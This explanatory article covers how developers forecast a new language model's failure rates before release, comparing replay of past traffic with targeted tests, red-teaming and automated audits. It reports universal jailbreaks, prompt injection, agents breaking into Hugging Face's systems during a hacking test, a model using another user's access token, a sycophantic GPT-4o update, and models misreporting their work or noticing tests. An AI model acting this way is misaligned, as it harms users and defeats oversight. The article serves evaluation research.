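# Simulating deployment to predict how safely a new language model will behave

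## What it means to forecast a model's behaviour before release

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a user's messages. Many now also search the web, run code and edit files on the user's behalf. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, release a new model every few months. Each one behaves a little differently from its predecessor, and sometimes worse. For example, it may insult people more readily or claim to have finished work that it never did. Forecasting a model's behaviour before release means predicting which such failures users will meet, and how often, while the developer can still fix the model or hold it back.

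### What a developer knows before a release

A *candidate model* is a new model that has finished training but has not yet been released to users. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it ran its full set of safety tests and collected feedback from nearly 200 partners with early access, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). It also tested the model's cyberattack and biology skills through red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic (2026) also publishes system cards, with a short summary of each. Readers must take much of what these reports say on trust. The *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by analysts at Simula, found that some headline results depended on internal testing methods and on settings that outsiders cannot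 use, and that this was common across the industry.

The developer can run the candidate model on any text. It also has records of what people asked the previous model and how that model responded. These real conversations and tasks are called *production traffic*. A failure's *production rate* is how often it was measured in that traffic, usually per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is one answer from the model. The developer knows the previous model's production rates, at least for the failures it has thought to count, but has none for the candidate model.

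Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so developers count failures with a *grader*, a language model instructed to label whether an answer contains a given failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the OpenAI paper that supplies most of the evidence on this subject, used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader and had it label only the last answer in each conversation. Automatic scoring is sometimes wrong. GPT-5.5 scored poorly on one of OpenAI's tests for hateful content, but OpenAI found that the cause was requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

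Some failures can't be identified from a model's answer alone. Current models write out some reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. One failure that Williams and colleagues track, "fabricated facts", is presenting something as true when the chain of thought indicates that it is not. A grader that sees only the answer can't tell whether the model made up the claim or was mistaken.

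### Can it fail, and how often will it?

Williams and colleagues distinguish two purposes of testing a model before release. Testers may want to find out whether the model can be made to fail under pressure and in very rare situations, or what goes wrong in ordinary use and how often.

Tests of whether a model can be made to do harm follow a fairly standard procedure, which *Declare and Justify* (2024) lays out for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators list the ways a system could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those harms, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If it can, they take some action, such as withholding the release. It hardly matters how natural the prompt is. If a model will give usable help with a chemical weapon under a contorted prompt that one user in ten million would write, that is worth knowing, because that user may be the one to worry about.

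A determined tester can eventually get almost any model to produce an insult or falsely claim to have finished its work, so a developer learns little from one such success. The developer needs to know how often the model will do these things once people use it, and a test score doesn't measure that. A model that does well on one set of tests may still behave differently in use, as the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in *Under the radar* (2024).

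The reason is easiest to see in a formula. Sort all the conversations that users bring into kinds, numbered 1 to *n*. Let *w* be the share of turns that belong to each kind, and *f* the fraction of those turns in which the model fails. The rate in use is then

*r* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

that is, how common each kind is, times how often the model fails in it, summed over the kinds. Here is an invented example with three kinds of conversation, where the failure is an abusive answer.

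| Kind of conversation | Turns per 100,000 | Old model fails in | Failures | New model fails in | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions and tasks | 89,900 | 0.01% | 9 | 0.04% | 36 |
| Angry talk about other people | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Requests to write abuse | 100 | 20% | 20 | 10% | 10 |
| All | 100,000 | | 39 | | 56 |

A safety team testing for abuse would naturally collect requests to write abuse. On that test, the new model fails in 10% of cases, compared with 20% for the old one. But the new model is worse in use, with 56 failures per 100,000 turns against the old model's 39. This is because it fails slightly more often in ordinary conversations, which make up nearly all of the traffic but which nobody would have thought to test.

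The shares matter as much as the failure fractions. If requests to write abuse doubled to 200 turns in 100,000, replacing ordinary questions, the old model's rate would rise from 39 to 59 even though the model had not changed.

In practice no developer could list every kind of conversation, let alone measure each, but it can draw past turns at random. Each kind then appears in proportion to its share, so the fraction of failed answers in the sample estimates the overall failure rate. In *deployment simulation*, which is based on this idea, the developer replays past conversations with the candidate model and counts the failures in its answers. The estimate reflects the past mix of conversations, which may differ from the mix after release.

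### Harassment in GPT-5.5

OpenAI published both kinds of number for GPT-5.5. One comes from Challenging Prompts, a test set of real conversations that OpenAI chose because earlier models had handled them badly. On harassment, GPT-5.5 gave an acceptable answer in 82.2% of these conversations and failed in the other 17.8%. OpenAI also replayed a broadly representative sample of recent traffic and estimated that about 0.056% of turns would contain potential harassment.

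The gap is a factor of about 300, but that figure is only a rough guide because the two measures are not strictly comparable. The Challenging Prompts score is a fraction of a hand-picked set, and OpenAI warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic. The traffic figure is an extrapolation to all of the model's output. The criteria are also worded differently. An answer fails Challenging Prompts if OpenAI's policy disallows the content, while the traffic estimate counts answers that would be marked as *potentially* violating the policy. The traffic estimate also leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards, so the company expected users to see harassment at a rate below 0.056%. OpenAI called the method experimental and said that its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

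Still, differences in definition are unlikely to explain a factor of 300. Most of it must come from the choice of conversations, as the formula would lead us to expect. Someone who read only the Challenging Prompts score might think that GPT-5.5 harasses people in one in six conversations. The traffic estimate is low enough that a reader might consider the matter closed, but at a hypothetical ten million turns a day it would still mean 5,600 such answers daily.

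### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast that can turn out false needs to name a specific failure, predict how often it will occur, fix a procedure for measuring that rate, and be checked against a measurement after release. A claim such as "the new model should be safer" is too vague to be clearly proved false.

The harassment forecast for GPT-5.4, the model before GPT-5.5, had all of these. Williams and colleagues defined the failure as abusive, hostile or threatening content directed at a person or group, excluding attacks on protected classes, which they counted separately as hate. They forecast 36.5 cases per 100,000 turns. They froze the grader's instructions and fixed the forecast before they looked at the outcome. Then they ran the same grader on real GPT-5.4 conversations from a two-week window that opened seven days after launch. They measured 63.4 cases per 100,000 turns,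 so the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7. Whether that error is acceptable depends on what the forecast is used for.

The forecast and the later measurement need to use the same grading procedure. If OpenAI had rewritten the grader's instructions between the two, a stricter grader could have produced a higher count from the same answers, and nobody could tell whether the forecast was wrong or the grading had changed. A fixed grader can still be inaccurate, though. If it misses half of all harassment in the simulation, it will miss roughly half in production too, and the two counts can agree while both are wrong. A successful forecast therefore shows that the developer can predict what its grader will count. Somebody still has to check the grader's labels to find out how well that count matches real harassment. Because only the developer holds the production traffic, it also has to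 score its own forecast.

### Judging evaluators by their predictions

The idea of grading evaluators on their forecasts predates OpenAI's method. In April 2024, Alan Chan argued in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that developers lacked a way to tell how far their test results carried over to the real world. Users kept finding prompts that no evaluator had tried. For instance, they got GPT-4 to break its safety rules shortly after its release, despite extensive testing. Chan distinguished between two things one would need to know, the range of conditions a model will meet and how it will behave in them. These correspond to *w* and *f* in the formula, and Chan's proposal concerns *f*.

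He called it a *prediction evaluation*. In his main example, a developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator. The regulator builds more tests of the same general type, with more varied inputs, and describes them in detail to the developer's staff, who sit in a monitored room where they cannot run the model on the new tests. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed on each test, and the regulator compares the predictions with the results. A developer that does little better than chance does not understand its model very well, and the regulator might ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

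Chan acknowledged problems with scoring developers' predictions. A developer that doubts its tests could run more of them and skip the predictions. Perhaps nobody can predict such results well, in which case the scores would not separate careful developers from careless ones. Underestimating a dangerous capability is also worse than overestimating it, but a regulator that punishes underestimates more heavily would encourage developers to exaggerate the danger. Chan suggested grading the reasoning behind a prediction as well as the prediction itself.

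He also wanted a baseline, such as a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, like its size. The harassment forecast shows why this is a good idea. GPT-5.2, the preceding model in OpenAI's comparison, had a harassment rate of 56.0 per 100,000 turns in production. A forecaster who knew nothing about GPT-5.4 and just copied that number would have come closer to the measured 63.4 than Williams and colleagues did with their forecast of 36.5.

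Chan's developer predicts the results of more tests, and success there is only indirect evidence about real use. Deployment simulation tries to predict the rate in production directly. This changes what must be hidden from the developer. Chan has to withhold the model, because running it would reveal the test results. In a deployment simulation, the developer can run the candidate model freely but must not see the outcome in production.

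### Replaying the past with a changed system

Replay comes from older work on systems unrelated to chatbots. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, studied how Microsoft's search engine Bing placed advertisements. Bing's engineers could test a new scoring model on a random group of users, but each experiment needed a finished implementation and typically took a couple of months. The researchers instead asked how the system would have performed if the new model had been in place when the existing data were collected.

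Sometimes plain replay can answer this. In an example from Bottou and colleagues, an engineer can test a new image-recognition program by running it on a representative set of photographs with known labels and averaging the errors. They explain that this requires knowing every step from the part that changed to the measured result. In image recognition, those steps are the new program and the rule for scoring errors, and the engineer has both.

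The effect of changing an advertising system depends on how users respond. Nobody has a formula for whether a user would have clicked on an advertisement she never saw, so replaying the old data is not enough. Bottou and colleagues therefore introduced random variation into the live system. An advertisement needed a minimum score to appear in the prominent position above the search results, and for five weeks the system multiplied that minimum by a random factor, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7, on each of 22 million result pages. To estimate what a lower minimum would have done, they gave more weight to the pages that had received a low factor. Each page's weight was the probability of its factor under the proposed setting divided by the probability under the setting actually used.

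They then checked the estimates against results from a separate slice of traffic where the minimum was about 18% lower, and they matched closely. Forecasting the behaviour of an unreleased language model is harder because the forecast has to hold for future traffic. Here, both slices came from the same weeks, so they had much the same mix of searches.

A single answer from a chatbot resembles the image program more than the advertisement. The developer has the conversation up to the user's last message, and can run the candidate model on it and the grader on the resulting answer. The user's next message is like the click, because it would depend on an answer the user never saw. Williams and colleagues, who cite the Bing work as a precedent, have the candidate model write only one answer per conversation.

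## What targeted tests and red-teaming can and cannot predict

Developers recently began replaying past conversations to check a model before release. They still rely heavily on the older checks, which are red-teaming and *targeted evaluations*, test sets that each probe one known kind of failure. When OpenAI announced its replay method in June 2026, it was using Challenging Prompts for its system cards and launch decisions, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

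### Tests built from past failures

In Challenging Prompts, the candidate model writes a new answer to each of the conversations that earlier models handled badly, and a grader checks the answer against OpenAI's policy for that category. The score, which OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", is the share of answers that contain nothing the policy disallows. OpenAI tests the model without the filters used with it in ChatGPT.

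The percentage scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Sol is the flagship of the three GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI released in July 2026.

| Category | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 97.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 100 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Extremism | 100 | 92.5 | 96.2 |
| Hate and harassment | 94.3 | 100 | 98.2 |
| Self-harm | 98.7 | 91.7 | 94.5 |
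| Gore | 83.1 | 80.0 | 70.8 |
| Sexual content | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.6 | 93.8 | 97.3 |

OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5.6 models perform about as well as their predecessors except on gore. The smaller differences deserve little weight, partly because some of the test sets seem to be tiny. Every extremism score in OpenAI's table matches a whole number of answers out of 53, such as 49 (92.5%) or 51 (96.2%). If the set holds 53 conversations, Sol beat GPT-5.5 by two answers. The gore scores fit a set of 65, on which GPT-5.5 would have failed 13 times and Sol 19 times.

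The same model's scores also change between reports. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 95.9% on self-harm and 86.8% on hate. In July, it reported 91.7% and 100%. OpenAI merged the hate and harassment tests between the two reports, and it warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should compare scores only within one table.

A developer can compare results within one table to learn whether the candidate model repeats its predecessors' known mistakes. If it handles difficult conversations about self-harm worse than the old model did, it will probably also handle similar conversations worse after deployment. The test doesn't measure how many such conversations users will have.

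### Simulated users

In Challenging Prompts, the earlier conversation is fixed and the candidate model writes only the last answer. In a simulated-user test, another program, normally a language model, plays the user and reacts to what the candidate model writes. OpenAI runs such tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, with simulated users designed to be realistic but adversarial. It grades every message from the candidate model, and the score is the share of those messages that comply with policy.

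Tests that use long conversations are attractive because some failures build up over many turns and would not appear in any single answer. In *GPT-5.6*, an outside review of the system card, thezvi called the tests an excellent idea because the cases in which models had helped bring about terrible outcomes all involved long conversations.

It is less clear what the scores predict. OpenAI scored GPT-5.4 at 98.5% and GPT-5.5 at 82.0% on the mental health test, so the share of messages breaking policy rose from 1.5% to 18%. Yet thezvi could not recall any complaints about GPT-5.5 having unusual problems with mental health. One person's memory is weak evidence, and many harms of this kind would never become public. thezvi also doubted the measure, because never breaking the policy may protect the developer more than it helps a user in danger.

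OpenAI found a similar mismatch, with better data, when it updated the models in ChatGPT in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the new version of Sol scored 90.1% on simulated self-harm conversations, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced, a statistically significant drop. Yet OpenAI's online experiments showed no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm. The company promised to keep monitoring and to investigate the disparity. The published figures don't establish the cause. The simulated users may push the model in ways that real users rarely do, or the online experiments may not have been sensitive enough to detect a real change.

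Simulated users can differ a lot from real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares customer-service agents' conversations with simulated customers to the same agents' conversations in production. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89.0% of production conversations, but in only 22.4% of simulated ones. Simulated conversations also ran longer, with 55.0% reaching six user turns, compared with 24.0% in production.

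The simulation still ranked four versions of one agent fairly well, placing the best and worst correctly but swapping the middle two. The correlation between simulated and production scores was 0.74, although a correlation over four points is weak evidence. The largest gap was for the worst version, which scored 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in production. A developer could reasonably use this kind of test to choose between versions, but shouldn't read the scores as production rates.

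### Red-teaming

A red-teamer starts with something the model should refuse to do and looks for a way to make it comply. The result is either a working attack or a report that nobody found one in the time available.

OpenAI hired four private organisations to test GPT-5.6 for more than a month, using both human experts and automated attacks. They mainly looked for *universal jailbreaks*, which are prompts or techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI gave them advantages that a real attacker wouldn't have, including access to the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and immediate feedback on what the safety classifiers flagged. It fixed everything they reported before launch.

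The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got similar access. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix these too, but AISI expected that a skilled and well-informed team would find similar jailbreaks with further red-teaming. The testers could not say how many users would try to break the model, or how many of those would succeed without the extra access.

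Developers also automate the search. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours (GPUs are the chips that run these models) looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards recording but not blocking, the attacker solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% for Sol without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time in the first campaign. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that particular attack's success rate fell to 0%.

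Results like these can look like failure rates, but they depend heavily on how hard the testers try. In one of OpenAI's tests, simulated attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it resists every one of *n* attempts. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the model's chance of passing is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, the model withstands a single attempt 99% of the time and a hundred attempts about 37% of the time. Using either figure to forecast behavior in deployment requires knowing how many attempts real attackers will make, and real attackers also learn from one attempt to the next.

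Some outside testers look for jailbreaks, while others measure dangerous skills or look for deception or sabotage. Apollo Research, a company that specialises in tests for deception, had only three days to examine GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model.

### Auditors that invent their own scenarios

Human red-teamers are slow, and a fixed test set contains only the situations that somebody wrote down. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses language models to do much of the red-teaming. A researcher writes a short instruction in plain English, such as to test whether the model will deceive its employer to protect itself. An auditor model turns this into a scenario by writing the background, playing the user and making up the replies of any tools the tested model tries to use. It can also rewind the conversation and take it in a different direction. A judge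 model then reads the transcript and scores it for traits including deception and flattery.

At launch Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 models. Some models tried to report supposed wrongdoing to outsiders even when it was plainly harmless, like a company dumping clean water into the sea. Petri 2.0, from January 2026, added 70 scenarios and a check that makes the auditor revise unrealistic steps, because models often notice that a scenario is staged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that AISI used its own version of the tool on Astra.

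An auditor of this kind can test many scenarios in a few hours, and it is good at finding possible behaviour that no one has seen yet. But it only measures how often a behaviour occurs in the scenarios it invents. If a model deceives its employer in 5% of them, the rate in real use depends on how often users create similar situations, which might be almost never.

Anthropic relies on automated audits for much of its alignment testing. The *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (February 2026) compares the new model's audit scores with those of earlier Claude models and concludes that its overall rate of misaligned behaviour was about as low as that of Opus 4.5. Some of the most concrete failures in the report occurred when Anthropic's staff used the model for ordinary work. In one case, the model came across another user's access token and used it without asking. These failures are closer to evidence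 about real use than any audit score is, though Anthropic's engineers are not typical users.

The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gives the results of Google DeepMind's automated content tests as changes from Gemini 3 Pro, and also reports red-teaming by specialists from outside the development team. These results show whether the new model did better or worse on Google's prompts, but not how often users will receive a harmful answer.

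### Where the scores stop being forecasts

All these methods depend on someone thinking of the failure, or at least of the kind of situation that would provoke it. Even Petri needs starting instructions. An incident in July 2026 shows how damaging this limitation can be. While working on a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident centered on very difficult problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks.

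OpenAI wrote a test for that behaviour only after the incident. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding infrastructure, where the model was not supposed to look. At maximum reasoning effort and without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4% of runs. Such a result before July would have been a strong warning. Astra never attacked the decoy, but OpenAI cautioned that this provides limited evidence about how the model would treat other restrictions.

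Scores on prompts chosen for their difficulty do not measure how often a model produces disallowed content in ordinary use, as the harassment figures for GPT-5.5 showed, and they can also miss a change in that frequency. On Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.5 and Sol score almost the same for sexual content, at 94.4% and 94.8%, so a developer with only these scores would have no reason to look for an increase. When OpenAI replayed ordinary traffic, however, it forecast that disallowed sexual content would become 40% more common with Sol, rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. OpenAI had not yet checked that forecast against real use when it published it, so the test scores might turn out to be the better guide.

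Williams and colleagues converted test scores into estimated rates by fitting a line, on logarithmic scales, relating earlier models' scores on Challenging Prompts to their measured production rates. Replaying traffic gave the better estimate for six of nine categories.

Selecting tests from past failures also biases the comparison in favor of the new model, while a random sample of traffic doesn't. Suppose two models each get 1 in 100 factual questions wrong, but not the same ones. If the developer tests both on the questions the old model got wrong, the old model will fail nearly all of them and the new one about 1%, even though the two are equally accurate. OpenAI's factuality test uses conversations in which users of earlier models flagged an error, and thezvi suspected that this biased it against GPT-5.5 and wanted scores for older models as a check.

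Test results also depend on the set-up around the model. OpenAI tested Sol in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and it did something harmful or unauthorised in 18.8% of cases. The figure was 8.0% when OpenAI added the default instructions that tell the model when to ask for confirmation. The rate without those instructions is useful for judging the model's own caution, but it would be a poor prediction of what users will see, since they get the instructions by default.

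Finally, tests become less informative as models improve. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, hoping the model will obey them. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of such attacks in OpenAI's test using connected apps, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1%, GPT-5.4 99.8% and GPT-5.5 100%. Researchers call such a test *saturated*. It can still detect that a new model is much worse, but it can't distinguish between two good ones, and a perfect score is little evidence of how a model will handle attacks outside the set. OpenAI had a harder version for web searches and tool calls, on which Sol reached 91.0%, but by September OpenAI had retired both tests. Challenging Prompts replaced an older set for the same reason. Harder replacements keep the tests informative, but their scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so nobody can follow one measure across several years of models.

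### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure that these methods missed came from an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

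*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) explains what went wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

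Before launch, the update went through OpenAI's usual checks. It scored well on the company's test sets. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of real users while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its tone and style felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the good test scores and A/B results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

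The A/B test had none of the weaknesses of a hand-picked test set, because real users brought their own conversations and the model had no staged scenario to recognise. It missed the flattery because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and flattering answers score well on that. Running a model on realistic traffic is therefore not enough. Replaying past conversations with the new GPT-4o would presumably have produced many flattering answers, but someone would still have had to tell a grader to count them, or notice them while reading.

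OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users opt in to trying models early. A few months later, it reported results from a sycophancy test in the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). Such a test should catch a repeat of the same failure, but not a new kind of failure that nobody has a test for.

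### Failures that ordinary traffic almost never contains

The older methods are still useful. In its own comparison, OpenAI rates traditional tests as better for failures that are rare but severe. It didn't expect its replay experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A contorted prompt that gets help with a chemical weapon may be far rarer than that, but a red team can write one deliberately and study how the model responds.

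Red-teaming is also useful because past traffic, however large the sample, contains only the attacks that people tried on earlier models. Someone who wants to misuse the new model will invent attacks for it, and may keep changing them until one works. A red team at least tries to do the same.

thezvi welcomed OpenAI's shift towards measuring ordinary traffic, because he doesn't much mind that a determined user can trick a model into hateful statements as long as these are rare in practice. A jailbreak that leaves a model's hacking skills almost intact is another matter. OpenAI did not need to estimate how many people would find the one in GPT-5.6 before it strengthened the safeguards.

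## How replaying past conversations produces a forecast

In March 2026, OpenAI piloted deployment simulation as a pre-release check for GPT-5.4. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company used the results mainly to look for large regressions and would have investigated further if the most serious failures had become much more common.

### One conversation, step by step

In an invented conversation, a user planning a trip asks GPT-5.2 for cheap hostels in Lisbon, and GPT-5.2 lists four with their prices. She asks whether the cheapest one is open in January. GPT-5.2 answers, and she thanks it.

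To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour with the procedure that Williams and colleagues describe, the developer first draws user messages at random from GPT-5.2's recent traffic. Estimating a rate per turn requires giving every eligible message the same chance of being drawn, so a conversation with ten user messages is ten times as likely to contribute one as a conversation with a single message.

Suppose the draw picks the question about January. The developer deletes everything after that question, which here means GPT-5.2's answer and the user's thanks. The remaining conversation, called a *prefix*, contains the request for hostels, GPT-5.2's list and the question about January.

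GPT-5.4 then writes its own answer to the prefix, a step called *resampling*, with settings and tools as close as possible to those of real use. For example, GPT-5.4 might reply that it has checked the hostel's website and that the hostel is open all winter, even though the record of its tool use contains no search.

Next, an automated audit searches all the new answers for kinds of misaligned behaviour that the developer isn't tracking yet. If it finds one that matters, the developer adds it to the list. OpenAI already tracks "lying about tools", so the hostel answer is not a new kind.

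The developer then freezes the instructions for a grader for each failure on the list and runs the graders on the answers. The grader for lying about tools flags the hostel answer, but the harassment grader doesn't. If the graders find 400 cases of lying about tools in 200,000 answers, the forecast is 200 per 100,000 turns.

Williams and colleagues adjust the counts slightly. For *K* cases in *N* answers, they use

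(*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1)

With 400 cases, this barely changes the forecast. With no cases, it gives a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000 instead of zero. A forecast of zero would imply that the failure is impossible, and if a case later occurred, the error couldn't be expressed as a ratio.

After GPT-5.4's release, the developer samples real conversations with it and runs the same graders on its answers. Williams and colleagues check whether the rate of each failure rose or fell as predicted, and how close the predicted rate was to the actual one. They also audit the real conversations for important failures missing from the list.

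### When the estimate is right

Williams and colleagues write *r*(X→Y) for the rate of a given failure when model X answers conversation prefixes from model Y's deployment. Their forecast of *r*(5.4), the rate when GPT-5.4 is in use, is *r*(5.4→5.2), the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment.

To see what has to hold for that to work, let *p*(*h*) be the probability that X's answer to a prefix *h* fails in the simulation, and *q*(*h*) the probability that it fails in real use. Then

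*r*(X→Y) = average of *p*(*h*) over prefixes from Y's traffic

*r*(X) = average of *q*(*h*) over prefixes from X's traffic

*p* and *q* are equal if X's users bring the same mix of conversations as Y's users did, and if X behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real product. A change in the mix is called *prefix shift*. It can happen because people start using the new model for different things, and also because GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier answers in the replayed prefixes, while GPT-5.4 will write its own in real use. *Environment fidelity* is how closely the simulated software and tools match the real ones, and poor fidelity makes *p* differ from *q*.

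A forecast can also be right by luck, when errors from the prefixes and the simulated environment offset each other. After release, the developer can separate these errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The prefixes are then of the same kind, so any real gap between *r*(5.4→5.4) and *r*(5.4) must come from the simulated environment. A gap between *r*(5.4→5.2) and *r*(5.4→5.4) comes from the prefixes.

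Chance adds some error even when both conditions hold. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so a count of 400 cases has an error of about 20, or 5%, while a count of four has an error of about two, or 50%. A replay therefore needs hundreds of thousands of conversations to estimate the rate of an uncommon failure.

### Why the candidate model writes only one answer

The hostel user was thanking GPT-5.2 for its answer, so the developer can't reuse her message as a reply to GPT-5.4's. To continue the conversation, the developer would need a language model to play her part, which would make the simulation less realistic.

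In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. They still call simulating a single answer an approximation, because it leaves out how the user and the model adapt to each other.

This kind of forecast is likely to be too low for failures that build up slowly over a conversation. If GPT-5.4 encouraged a user's delusion a little more in each answer, the replay would record only its next step, starting from wherever GPT-5.2 had left the user. Drawing messages from anywhere in a conversation helps somewhat, because many prefixes are already several turns long and so the replay includes late answers.

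### Whose conversations OpenAI replays

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

| Model | Dates of the conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

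All four are the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. OpenAI never released a GPT-5.3 Thinking. The main forecast used prefixes from GPT-5.2 conversations to predict what would happen in the GPT-5.4 conversations. The newest prefix was almost six weeks older than the first of those GPT-5.4 conversations.

The data come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save to a user's history, and ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies. They also left out the API, through which other businesses build products on the models; Codex, OpenAI's coding agent; and everything written by OpenAI employees. Conversations with attached files are missing too, because the processing software couldn't handle them.

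The forecasts and the later measurements cover the same kinds of use, so these gaps don't make the forecasts wrong, but they limit what people can learn from even a good forecast. If a new model often invented figures when summarising uploaded reports, neither the replay nor the check after release would count these cases. A company that builds a product on the API can't assume that the ChatGPT rates apply to it.

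To protect privacy, software removed account identifiers and other identifying information before the conversations went into the evaluations, and OpenAI published only aggregate results. Outsiders therefore can't check the labels on individual cases.

Removing information from a conversation can also distort the measurement. When OpenAI replayed conversations with GPT-5.5, fabricated facts appeared to become more common. The company suspected that its removal of personal details was causing false alarms, which might affect GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. For example, if the software deleted a date that the user gave, an answer that mentions a date could look made up. OpenAI said it would investigate further.

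### The 20 failures

Of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked for GPT-5.4, eleven concern content that OpenAI's policies disallow.

| Disallowed content | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|
| Harassment | Abuse, hostility or threats aimed at a person or group, apart from hate |
| Hate | Abusive, demeaning or violent content about protected classes |
| Extremism | Praise, propaganda, recruitment or help for extremist causes |
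| Violence | Disallowed graphic depictions of violence or injury |
| Violent wrongdoing | Help with violent harm or related crimes |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | Help with illegal conduct that involves no direct violence |
| Self-harm | Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide |
| Sexual content | Sexual content that the policy disallows |
| Sexual content involving minors | Any such content that involves minors |
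| Mental health | Echoing or escalating delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs |
| Emotional reliance | Encouraging harmful dependence on the model, or manipulating the user |

The other nine concern misaligned behaviour, most of it some form of dishonesty towards the user.

| Misaligned behaviour | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presenting something as true when the chain of thought indicates that it isn't |
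| Conceals uncertainty | Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete |
| Misrepresenting work completion | Claiming to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so |
| Lying about tools | Misstating what a tool returned, or inventing a result |
| Calculator hacking | Using the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search |
| Claims background work | Telling the user that it is working in the background when it isn't |
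| Confirmation hacking | Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task |
| Claims real-world experiences | Claiming first-hand physical experiences, possessions or contacts |
| Evaluation awareness | Stating in the chain of thought that it is being tested |

Evaluation awareness matters because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would distort the other counts, though it doesn't harm the user by itself.

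The dishonest behaviours are much more common. Graders found 256 cases of misrepresented work per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2's production traffic, slightly more than the total of about 241 for all eleven kinds of disallowed content. Extremism, the rarest of the eleven, occurred less than once per 100,000 turns.

No grader in this list is specifically for general flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update in April 2025. The graders for mental health and emotional reliance would catch some of the worst cases, but the audit would have to catch the rest. The forecasts leave out any fault that neither the graders nor the audit catch.

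### How far to trust the graders

Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards and ran them at high reasoning effort. They accept that the graders may be imperfect. False alarms in particular can make a forecast look better than it is.

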